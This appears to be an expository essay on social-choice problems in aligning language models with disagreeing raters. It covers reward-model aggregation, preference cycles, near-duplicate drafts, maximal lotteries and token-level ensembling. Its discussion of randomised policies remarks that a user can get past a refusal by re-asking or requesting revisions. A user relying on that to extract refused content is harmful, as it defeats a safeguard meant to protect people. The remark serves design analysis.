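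A long task can involve people with different time horizons. An agent that works on a program for weeks, for example, may serve a sales team that needs something to show on Friday and engineers who will have to maintain the code for years. Tidying the code is like work in Pitis's example, and adding a feature is like play. Something similar could happen with a tutor that students use for a whole term, if some raters care about how a student feels after today's lesson and others about what she knows at the exam. Long tasks also produce test results, complaints and surprises, so differences in belief begin to matter. Pitis extends his argument to systems that choose at random among options, as language models do, but he presents this extension as a practical matter, not a principle of rational choice.

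Which problem appears depends on how the developer combines the judgments. A panel that votes afresh at each stage, with the same votes each time, is time invariant by design, so it may keep putting off the tidying. An agent trained to maximise one score with one discount factor won't do that, because it always discounts delay at the same rate. But that rate may match no rater's, as in the example of the average, and the agent may then choose one plan when every rater prefers the same alternative. How often either problem occurs in practice is unknown, because these studies didn't measure the patience of people who rate AI agents.

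### A minority that loses every time

A group can keep to its plans and still treat some members badly. *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (AIhub, 2024), which describes research by Chandak, Goel and Peters, gives the example of five friends who go out together once a week. Three would be happy with a film every week, but the other two would never be happy with one, and both want to go to an amusement park in the first three weeks. If the group follows the majority each week, it sees five films, and the same two people lose every time. No vote is cyclic or contradictory, and reordering the weeks would not change the outcome.

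Chandak and colleagues propose that a group's influence should match its size. If a share of the voters agree on an option in some rounds, they should get that share of those rounds, rounded down. No rule can always guarantee more than this. The three film lovers agree in all five weeks, so they should get 60% of five, which is three. The other two agree in three weeks, so they should get 40% of three, which rounds down to one.

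Voting rules can give a group two kinds of guarantee about the results. The weaker one requires that in enough rounds at least one member likes the result, though it may be a different member each time. The stronger one requires that a single member likes enough of the results. Voting rules can meet the stronger guarantee if all the rounds are known in advance. A rule called sequential Phragmén meets the weaker one without any information about future rounds. Each decision adds a load of 1, which is divided among the supporters of the winning option so that the highest individual total is as low as possible. Supporters who already carry more load are therefore given less of the new load. In each round, the rule picks the option for which that highest total is lowest.

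The researchers also tested their approach on the Moral Machine dataset, which contains millions of choices about what a self-driving car should do in life-threatening dilemmas. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, so the researchers treated each country as one voter. A single model trained on an equal number of answers from every country behaved much like a majority vote in each round. Training a separate model for each country and combining the models' choices with proportional rules gave a more equal result but slightly lowered average satisfaction. This suggests that a single model trained on everyone's answers may repeatedly produce decisions that favour the same majority, even if nobody intends this.

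### Paying back the losers within one text

Proportional rules suit the five friends because one week's outing doesn't affect the value of the next. In a reply, the value of each sentence depends on the others. If three raters want a brisk tone and two want a warm one, a proportional rule could give them three brisk sentences followed by two warm ones. All five raters might like that mixture less than a reply that was brisk throughout or warm throughout. It would be even worse for an agent to write 60% of a program in one language and 40% in another to satisfy two camps of programmers.

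Compensation can also make the result depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the same three raters want a warning about cost and a warning about safety, and the other two want neither. Sequential Phragmén decides the first question for the majority, whose members then each carry a load of 1/3. A second win would raise that to 2/3, while a win for the minority would give its members a load of only 1/2 each, so the minority wins the second question. The reply therefore includes only the warning the panel votes on first. Simple majority voting would include both warnings in either order.

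Compensation also requires the group to remember its earlier decisions. Suppose a panel split 60–40 plans a five-stage project, giving the first three stages to the majority and the last two to the minority. If the panel forgets this after the third stage and applies the same guarantee to the remaining two, the minority is entitled to 40% of two stages, which rounds down to zero. It could then lose both stages planned for it.

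Millner and Heal describe the opposite mistake, in which a planner compensates someone who has already had her share. Twin sisters inherit equal sums. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignores the past sees that Bertha has more money and splits the remaining money equally between them, so Bertha pays for Ada's spending. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair, and conclude that a group with a fixed membership should usually take its history into account. A patient rater who accepts features now in return for tidying later is in Bertha's position.

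It is therefore better to make up for overruling a rater in a separate reply or task than later in the same one. A brisk answer to one question and a warm answer to another can both be good. Someone who uses the model often may notice that its manner varies, but each text will be coherent. Within a single text or plan, a proportional rule is safest for features that don't affect one another, such as whether successive examples come from sport or from cooking.

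### Combining complete policies

Another approach is to choose one complete policy for the whole task instead of deciding step by step. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider people who agree about how an environment works but want different things from an agent acting in it. Adding up their rewards is flawed because the result depends on the scale of each person's numbers. Doubling one person's rewards leaves her own favourite policy unchanged but may change which policy has the highest total. We can't find the correct scale by observing how people act, since they would act the same way on any scale.

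Voting avoids this because it uses only the order of each person's preferences, but there are far too many policies to list in order. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it leads to each situation and takes each action there. All possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. A person ranks a policy by the share of the shape's volume filled by policies she likes less. A policy's Borda score, for example, is the sum of these shares over all the people.

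Any flat cut through the centre of mass of such a shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. The policy at the centre is therefore at least as good, for every person, as about 37% of all policies. No higher figure can be guaranteed in general, though in a particular case some policy may be in everyone's top 1%. Alamdari and colleagues' max-quantile method finds the policy whose lowest ranking by any person is as high as possible.

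In a simulation with five warehouses, an agent could inspect only one at a time, and neglected warehouses tended to have accidents. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were on different scales. The policy with the highest total reward almost ignored one person. Its Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person gave 0.29, because that method, like maximising total reward, depends on scale. Borda and max-quantile both gave about 0.02.

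Choosing a complete policy avoids several problems of voting step by step. There is no order of votes to manipulate, and each of these methods can return a policy that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another. But the model gives everyone the same discount factor, which rules out the conflict that Pitis found. It also considers only policies that depend on the present situation alone, and the best plan in his example, to play once and then work, isn't one of them unless the agent keeps a record of having played. The agent must also stick to the policy. If the group chose again halfway through and ignored what each person had already received, it could make the planner's mistake with the twins.

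Scale is another obstacle. The simulation had 243 situations and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say they would need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of situations. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens after every possible beginning of a text. Most policies for choosing tokens produce gibberish, so every rater would prefer any policy that writes readable text to nearly all the others, and a guarantee of beating 37% of policies would be worthless. Developers would have to compare a shortlist of sensible policies, such as several differently trained models that each carry out the whole task, and the result would depend on who draws up the shortlist.

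## How a reward model combines raters who disagree

In the typical pipeline, the method of fitting the reward model settles disagreements between raters. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that a rater prefers y to z with probability

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. If one scores 1 point higher, she chooses it about 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. A developer fits the model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

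The formula treats disagreement and hesitation the same way. If 60% of raters firmly prefer one response and 40% firmly prefer the other, the fitted gap is the same as for a single rater who wavers and picks the first response 60% of the time.

### Borda's rule inside the reward model

Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that identifies the hidden voting rule. If the developer knows what share of raters prefer each response in every pair, and can give each response any score, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to one drawn at random from those compared, with a draw of the same response counting as half a win.

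The proof starts from the best fit, where no small change to any one score improves the match with the data. By calculus, this requires each response's predicted average win rate to equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of the fitted score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo had found the equation between predicted and actual win rates by 1929, in a paper on ranking the players in a tournament.

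Borda's rule can rank a Condorcet winner below another option. Suppose five raters judge the three replies about the locked filing cabinet: the full answer (A), the answer with caveats (B) and the refusal (C). Three raters rank them ABC and two rank them BCA. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But if the three replies are equally common, the Borda scores are 0.63 for B, 0.57 for A and 0.30 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B scores higher than A because all five raters rank it first or second, while two rank A last.

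If the developer replaces the five labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, the result changes, and the chatbot can learn to give a different reply. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A, the full answer, comes first. The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it treats a three-to-two majority like a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems use majority labels.

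### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues wanted to explain why standard training works so well even though Borda's rule fails several basic tests of majority voting. They attribute this to the fact that usually only one rater labels each pair, so one response gets the whole vote and the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking. They prove that if a single rater labels each pair and one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks that response first.

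However, the theorem is about the reply that wins in the recorded labels, which may not be the one that wins among the raters. Suppose we randomly pick one of the five raters to label each pair of filing-cabinet replies, picking again for each pair. The full answer wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The answer with caveats does so with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle, even though the five raters' majorities don't. If one rater instead labels all three pairs consistently, the result for that prompt is that rater's ranking.

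So the theorem doesn't show that training on single labels follows the majority of raters. A reward model also learns from many prompts at once and tends to give similar responses similar scores, so it averages over many single labels. This probably brings it back toward Borda's rule.

### How the mix of drafts decides the winner

A reward model's scores can't form a cycle, so its ranking for each prompt passes the first test of coherence. But the majorities behind the scores can, as in the original filing-cabinet panel, where two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through the same case in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. For the scores to match a two-thirds majority, the preferred draft must score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. The three differences around the cycle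 would then add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores they must add up to zero. The fitted scores therefore get at least one comparison wrong, and which one depends on how often each draft appears in the data.

| Share of drafts (A, B, C) | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.383 | A |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.500 | B |
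| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.617 | C |

In the first row, for example, A is compared with B 80% of the time and wins two-thirds of those comparisons. It is compared with C 10% of the time and wins a third of those, and with itself 10% of the time, which counts as half a win. This gives 0.533 + 0.033 + 0.050 = 0.617. In every row, the reply that beats the most common draft scores highest. If all three drafts were equally common, they would tie at 0.5.

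The fitted scores in the first row are about 0.48 for A, 0 for B and −0.48 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 72% of raters prefer the full answer to the refusal, but two-thirds actually prefer the refusal. The error hardly affects the overall fit because the data rarely include that comparison.

Training can turn this small lead into a large one. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. Suppose the original model gives the full answer 10% of the time. Training raises this to 16% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 10.

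The drafts usually come from the model itself, so this could set off a cycle between rounds of training, even if the raters' opinions stayed the same. Once the model mostly gave full answers, new comparisons would favour the refusal. Once it mostly refused, they would favour the caveats, and once it mostly gave caveats, they would favour full answers again. Keeping the old comparisons in the data would dampen this effect.

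Leaving out a comparison has a similar effect. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out that the fitted scores put A first if raters never compare A with C, B first if they never compare A with B, and C first if they never compare B with C. The choice of comparisons can therefore determine the outcome, just as the order of votes can in a meeting. The order in which the labels arrive makes no difference if the developer fits them all together.

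### Near-duplicate drafts

The mix of drafts can affect the winner even when there is no cycle. For the same five raters, the full answer is the Condorcet winner but the answer with caveats is the Borda winner. If the data contain four slightly reworded versions of the answer with caveats, each version scores 0.567 and the full answer scores 0.583, so the full answer now comes first. This happens because more of the full answer's comparisons are now with a reply that it narrowly beats.

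Social choice theorists call such near-duplicates clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the scores. They prove that the standard method isn't robust in this sense.

To illustrate the problem, the researchers had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the reward model scored romance highest. After they added near-duplicates, it scored art highest.

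Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-duplicates then split the weight that one of them would get alone. With these weights, the scores in the Paris example hardly changed when the clones were added. The example has only one prompt, simulated raters and unusually distinct topics. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how often clones cause problems in practice.

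Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common, since a language model often gives the same few answers in many wordings. They also note that the remedy depends on how the developer measures similarity. A measure that scored "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" as similar would merge responses that raters need to distinguish.

### Overruling a unanimous panel

With unrestricted scores, the fitted ranking passes the fifth test of coherence. If every rater prefers y to z, then any rater who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to that response, so y has the higher Borda score.

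Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, rather than fitting a separate score for each one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting these shared parameters can violate basic requirements of social choice. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the reward model may even reverse a preference that all raters share.

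In the following example, each of four drafts has a level of detail and a level of clarity, and the raters compare every pair equally often.

| Draft | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

Sixty percent of the raters always prefer more detail, and 40% always prefer less. When two drafts are equally detailed, all the raters prefer the clearer one. Drafts 1 and 2 are equally detailed and draft 2 is clearer, so every rater prefers draft 2. But the reward model's best-fitting weights are about 0.26 for detail and −0.28 for clarity, so it ranks draft 1 higher.

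The negative weight on clarity arises because only 60% of raters prefer draft 4 to draft 1, the same share that prefer draft 3 to draft 1, even though draft 4 adds three times as much detail. The fitted weighted sum accounts for this by lowering draft 4's score for its clarity. A weighted sum could represent any one of these raters perfectly, with a large weight on detail and a small positive weight on clarity. Some weighted sums are therefore consistent with the unanimous preference, but they don't fit the pooled data best.

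Halpern and colleagues note that perfect unanimity is rare, and that many developers train the features as well as the weights. But later work has found the same failure in richer kinds of reward model. A developer who compares complete responses could therefore still get results like the bakery reply. Ge and colleagues developed alternative rules with stronger guarantees. One of these, based on the Copeland rule, respects unanimity.

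### How common cycles are

The mix of responses matters most when majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring ties, scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. It also proves that with three or more raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

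If three raters rank responses at random, their majority preferences have a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle on any given set of three responses. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

Liu and colleagues extend this result to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. A rater picks each response as her first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The theorem requires raters to draw their rankings independently and all the weights to stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are.

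The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Because the weights stay within limits, every new response has a real chance of beating the others, whereas in practice many drafts are plainly worse. Independent draws also leave out shared structure, such as single-peaked preferences. Such structure probably explains why the small PrefLib datasets all had Condorcet winners.

A cycle among hundreds of responses may also be harmless, since one that involves only three poor responses won't affect what the chatbot says. Whether there is a Condorcet winner matters more. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, the chance of having one also falls toward zero as the number of responses grows, but much more slowly. With three raters, it roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples.

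None of this establishes how often majority preferences form cycles when real people judge chatbot responses. Dong and colleagues come closest to testing this, using human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. They found that as a reward model distinguishes more finely between responses, there are more preferences that no single score can fit. The model's total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

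But their measure of misfit also includes preferences that don't cycle. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer A to C. These preferences don't cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model can't fit them, because under the model the first two proportions imply that 80% should prefer A to C.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a component for cyclic preferences to the usual score. This improved a small model's result on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23%. Some of this modest gain may come from the model's greater flexibility.

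A direct count would require several raters to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, which few datasets record.

### Cycles among metrics and within a model

Researchers have found many cycles where the voters aren't people. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters that rank language models. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. With one vote per measure, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

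Gordienko and colleagues found cycles of this kind in 51 of 57 subjects. But they searched for cycles among 23 models, which can form 1,771 groups of three, so this doesn't mean a typical group has a 51 in 57 chance of cycling. Accuracy and speed also often conflict, whereas human raters may agree on a lot. The same study shows that Borda's rule is unstable in practice. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the researchers could reverse the order of two models by adding a third to the comparison.

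A single language model can also make inconsistent choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items. The models had to choose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording of the questions and the order of the options.

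One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. Yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. For nearly every combination of model and task, random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

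Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb conflicting views from its raters and from the people who wrote its training text, and so behave rather like a panel. Raters' disagreement would then survive training, but the experiment didn't trace the models' inconsistencies to their source. It also took several rankings to explain some models' choices about half-lives, where there is a right answer and conflicting values are an unlikely cause.

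These inconsistencies are compatible with the point that a reward model can't cycle, because a reward model ranks the possible responses to one prompt. "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than C?" are different prompts, so the scores don't guarantee that the answers will be consistent with each other.

### Choosing at random among cyclic replies

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, the developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and estimates what share of raters prefer each, instead of giving each response a single score. The chatbot then learns by playing against versions of itself in a game where the object is to produce the response that raters would prefer. The goal is a chatbot that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

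For one prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, this produces a maximal lottery, a random choice that no response or other random choice beats on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it. Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the model randomises only when there is no such winner.

In the filing-cabinet cycle, each reply gets a probability of one-third. In a three-way cycle with unequal majorities, the probability of each reply is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. The margins are 10, 20 and 30 points, so the lottery gives A a probability of one-third, B one-half and C one-sixth. Against an opponent who always plays A, the lottery draws B half of the time and loses by 10 points, and draws C a sixth of the time and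 wins by 30 points, so it breaks even on average.

The mix of drafts no longer matters, as long as the preference model's estimates are accurate. If the data contain few comparisons between A and C, the estimate for that pair may be inaccurate. Adding an exact copy of a response has no effect on the other responses, but Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-duplicate can still change the lottery, no matter how similar it is.

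Halpern and colleagues also report an advantage of maximal lotteries that doesn't depend on cycles. Comparisons show which response a rater prefers but not how much she benefits from it, so any method may choose a response with a much lower total benefit than another. Let η measure how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in benefit. When η is large, standard training without a drift penalty may achieve only about 1/η of the best possible total benefit, or less. A maximal lottery guarantees about 2/η of that total, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee more.

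Liu and colleagues present randomising as a way to preserve minority preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how limited that protection is. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses and there is no penalty for drifting, both Nash learning and standard training will always select that response, even though 49% prefer the other.

Kim and colleagues also note that a response can become less likely because raters like it more. In the example above, suppose a tenth of the raters move A from just below B to just above it. A's majority over B rises from 55% to 65%, but A's probability falls from a third to a quarter, because the larger margin between A and B increases the probability of C, the only response that beats A.

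### Whether a model that randomises is coherent

A maximal lottery does well on several of the coherence tests. It depends on the majorities for each pair of replies, not on the order of votes, and it never selects a reply that every rater ranks below an available alternative. The majorities still form a cycle, but the developer doesn't have to break it at an arbitrary point.

Randomising causes problems when people use the model more than once. Someone who asks about the filing cabinet on Monday may get full instructions, and on Tuesday the model may refuse because it considers them unsafe. Each reply makes sense by itself, but the two contradict each other. Randomising also makes the refusal almost useless. If each attempt has a one-third chance of producing the full answer, a user who asks five times has an 87% chance of getting it. The raters who want the model to refuse therefore have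 much less influence in practice than the fair share that a third of the probability appears to give them.

Most chatbots already vary their answers, since a model normally samples its words at random. That variation is harmless when it affects only the wording or the choice of examples. Pásztor and colleagues object to deliberate randomness in applications where consistency and reliability are critical. They propose training two policies, one that gives an answer and another that sees it and tries to give one that raters would prefer. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, this method has a solution in which neither policy randomises.

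In the cycle with unequal majorities, the first policy would choose B, because B's worst defeat, 55% to 45%, is the narrowest. The second policy would then reply with A. If the user kept asking for improvements, the model would move from A to C and then back to B. Pásztor and colleagues consider this useful, because a user can try each plausible answer until one suits her. It probably is useful for questions of taste, such as the tone of a speech, but on a question about safety she could get past a refusal by asking for one more revision.

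A developer could instead make one random draw for each user and keep to it. Each user would then get consistent answers and could not get around a refusal by asking again. This seems enough to call the model coherent, as long as the same draw covers all the answers that need to agree. The method would still be hard to justify to two people who asked the same question and got opposite answers.

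## Combining raters at every token

To combine raters at every token, a developer would have to find out what each rater wants next before each token is written. No human panel could do this for a long reply, so in practice a language model stands in for each rater, either trained on her preferences or prompted with her opinions, and the system combines the models' probabilities for the next token. Training a chatbot on scores for complete responses is not stepwise aggregation, even though the chatbot then writes token by token, because the raters' judgments were already combined in the score.

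### Writing in sequence does no harm by itself

Suppose a chatbot should give the following mix of replies to people who ask whether they can leave a phone charging overnight.

| Reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Yes, it is safe | 41% |
| Yes, it is risky | 9% |
| No, it is safe | 9% |
| No, it is risky | 41% |

For simplicity, this example treats "yes", "no", "it is safe" and "it is risky" as single tokens. The chatbot can match these shares exactly while writing from left to right. Half of the replies begin with "yes", so the chatbot should open with "yes" half the time. Replies that continue with "it is safe" make up 41 of those 50 percentage points, so after "yes" it should write "it is safe" 82% of the time. The full reply then appears with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, which matches its share.

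Blair and Larson define the general version, which they call the induced policy. At each point, a token's probability is the total probability of the texts that continue with that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that match the tokens so far. They prove that a model following this policy reproduces any chosen distribution over a finite set of complete texts. This works because, when the fractions along a text are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the text.

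So a group can decide which complete texts it prefers and still have the model write one token at a time. Any new incoherence must come from combining the raters' judgments separately at each token.

### Changing authors in the middle of a reply

The shares in the table come from two authors who sometimes slip. The first author writes "yes" at step one and "it is safe" at step two, each with probability 0.9 regardless of what came before. The second author writes "no" and "it is risky" in the same way. If a coin toss decides which author writes the whole reply, 18% of replies are mismatched, because each author slips at exactly one of the two steps 18% of the time.

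Now suppose the system averages the two authors' probabilities at each token. Each opening has a probability of 50%, and so does each ending, whatever the opening was. All four replies are equally likely, and half of them contradict themselves.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that drawing a token from the average of several models' next-token distributions is equivalent to picking one model at random and using it to generate that token. This explains the 50% mismatch rate. In half of the replies, the same model generates the first word and the rest, and 18% of these are mismatched. In the other half, the model changes after the first word, and 82% are mismatched.

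The system can avoid this by giving more weight to the author who better predicted the text so far. After "yes", the first author's weight rises to 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.1. The probability of "it is safe" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as under the induced policy, so mismatches fall back to 18%. This is the same arithmetic as the rule Desai and colleagues derived for people with different beliefs, except that here the weights change with the model's own words instead of with events in the world. After the complete reply "yes, it is safe", the first author has almost 99% of the weight, so the first few words of a longer reply would in effect determine which single author writes the rest.

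Simple averaging also produces far fewer mismatches if the authors take account of the text already written. If each author finishes the reply consistently 99% of the time after the opening she favours and 90% of the time after the other, averaging at each token produces mismatches in 5.5% of replies instead of 50%. Letting one author write each whole reply would reduce this to 1.9%.

### Experiments on short and long answers

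Engineers already combine language models token by token, mostly to get more accurate answers. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two kinds of token-level method. One averages the models' probabilities for the next token, and the other takes that token from a single selected model.

Fu and colleagues tested both averaging and random switching on school mathematics, general knowledge, science questions and logical reasoning. The two methods performed about equally well, as the theory predicts, but switching was about twice as fast because only one model ran for each token. Switching scored from 1 point below to 7 points above the best single model, depending on the models and the test. In one trial, three models from different developers took random turns writing solutions to mathematics problems. They got 69.9% right, while the best of them got 68.0% working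 alone.

If those models had ignored each other's words, few of their solutions would have made sense. The experiment is good evidence that models can write together without much harm if they read the preceding text. It is weaker evidence that writing together helps, because Fu and colleagues report the best of several weightings for each combination.

Combining models at every step can still help. Suppose a problem has two steps. One model gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Either model alone solves 9% of problems, and so does a system that picks one of them for each problem. Averaging their probabilities at every step gives a 50% chance of getting each step right, and so solves 25%. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging over complete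 answers can never beat the best single model, because its expected accuracy is a weighted average of the models' own accuracies. Averaging at each token can give higher or lower accuracy than that weighted average.

Combining models at every token can be considerably less accurate on long answers than using the better model alone. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, tested an existing method that averages the models' probabilities at every token and picks the most likely token. When two models answered multiple-choice questions without showing their reasoning, the method scored slightly higher than the better model on one test and slightly lower on another. When they wrote out their reasoning on a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.8% for the better model alone to 59.6% for the combination. With another pair of models, accuracy fell by 29.4 points.

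Yun and colleagues trace most of this to differences in where models divide words into tokens. If one model treats "Sofia" as a single token and the combined system writes only "So", that model has to continue from a fragment it would normally never see. It may then produce a wrong character, which every model reads as part of the text, and the errors build up.

Disagreement about what to say may explain some of the remaining loss, but the evidence is mixed. Yun and colleagues also tested two models that split more than 99% of common English words into the same tokens. Combining them at every token improved accuracy on the hard mathematics problems by 4.2 points over the better model but reduced it on easier ones by 5.9 points.

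Their remedy is to combine the models less often. One model drafts five tokens at a time and the others check them. The system averages the probabilities only where the models don't agree closely enough and averaging wouldn't break up a word. For the first pair, this raised accuracy on the hard problems from 59.6% to 77.4%, although the system combined the models at fewer than 4% of tokens. Across the experiments with this method, it combined them at about 5% of tokens in mathematics and 15% in other subjects.

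These results apply only partly to raters who disagree. On a mathematics problem, the same answer is correct for every model, so a correct first step from one is useful to the others, but raters who want opposite advice have no shared answer. The tests also score only the final answer, so a solution could change its style or method several times and still count as correct. Such changes wouldn't matter much in arithmetic, but they would in a letter or a piece of advice.

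### Adding up futures that can't all happen

A second fault arises when each rater judges a token by where it could lead, and taking earlier words into account doesn't fix it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to have for dinner, and the possible replies are "cook curry", "cook lasagne" and "order pizza". Rater 1 values these replies at 10, 0 and 6, and rater 2 values them at 0, 10 and 6.

| First word | Best case for rater 1 | Best case for rater 2 | Sum of best cases | Value of the actual reply |
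|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 10 (curry) | 10 (lasagne) | 20 | 10 |
| Order | 6 (pizza) | 6 (pizza) | 12 | 12 |

A system that adds up the best cases writes "cook", because 20 is more than 12. But it can then recommend only one dish, so the reply is worth 10 in total. If a coin toss decides between curry and lasagne, each rater has an expected value of 5, and both would have been better off with pizza. The raters have made the same mistake as the optimistic voters in the co-signing example, who supported the first item because they assumed the rest of the reply would turn out as they wished.

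*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) addresses this problem for an agent built from simpler subagents, each with its own rewards. For every available action, each subagent reports a Q-value, which is its estimate of the total reward it will receive if the agent takes that action now. A central arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

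Whether this works depends on how the subagents learn their Q-values. One method, Q-learning, calculates an action's value on the assumption that the subagent itself will make every later choice. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole then behaves worse than it could. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits them with naming this mistake the "illusion of control". Another method, Sarsa, learns from the choices the arbitrator actually makes and leads to the best overall policy.

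Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the error comes from doing two operations in the wrong order. The system should add up the advisers' values for each possible continuation and then take the highest total. Instead, it takes each adviser's highest value and adds those together. The result is never too low, but it is too high whenever no single continuation is best for every adviser.

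The error can also stop an agent from finishing anything. In an example adapted from Laroche and colleagues, two advisers have different goals, each worth 10. The agent can achieve either goal, which ends the task, or wait. Each adviser assumes that the agent will pursue that adviser's goal next, and a delay of one turn reduces a goal's value by a tenth, so each values waiting at 9. Waiting therefore scores 18 in total, while either goal scores 10. The agent waits, faces the same scores on the next turn, and waits again. A chatbot with this fault might keep adding remarks about how many things there are to consider, because each remark leaves every rater's favourite answer still possible.

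The agent in Pitis's example also never started its work, but that was because its raters differed in patience. Here both advisers are equally patient. Random choices don't solve the problem either, because the agent wrongly scores waiting as much better than acting, rather than scoring the two as equally good.

Laroche and colleagues compared three kinds of adviser in a simple maze game in which a character collects fruit and avoids ghosts. Advisers that assumed they would control the character got it stuck when they gave enough weight to the future. When they gave the future little weight, the character scored well but became unstable once the researchers added noise. Advisers that assumed all future moves would be random rated ghosts as so dangerous that the character left the fruit near them. The third kind predicted what the combined system would do next, much as the Sarsa learning algorithm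 does, and scored well even with noise.

The raters on the dinner panel must therefore know what the system would write after "cook". If it would write "curry", rater 1 should value "cook" at 10 and rater 2 at 0, and "order" wins by 12 to 10. A human rater who sees only the first word can't know how the reply will continue. A developer could have the current model finish the reply several times and ask her to judge the results, but she would then be judging complete responses again. The developer would also have to repeat this as training changed how the model finishes its replies.

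### The same mistake in a model's probabilities

A system can make this mistake even if nobody gives it explicit values. According to the summary in *TreeBoN* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues showed in *From r to Q* (2024) that the change in a token's log probability during training can serve as an estimate of how good that token is. The estimate also includes the value of what the model can go on to write.

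A model trained on one rater's preferences will give a high probability to any token from which it could go on to write something she likes. This is useful when that model writes the whole text. But if a system multiplies several such models' probabilities at each token, it is in effect adding up values that were each calculated as if a different model would write the rest of the text.

The dinner example shows how large the error can be. Suppose each rater's model assigns each reply a probability proportional to e^(v/2), where v is the reply's value to that rater.

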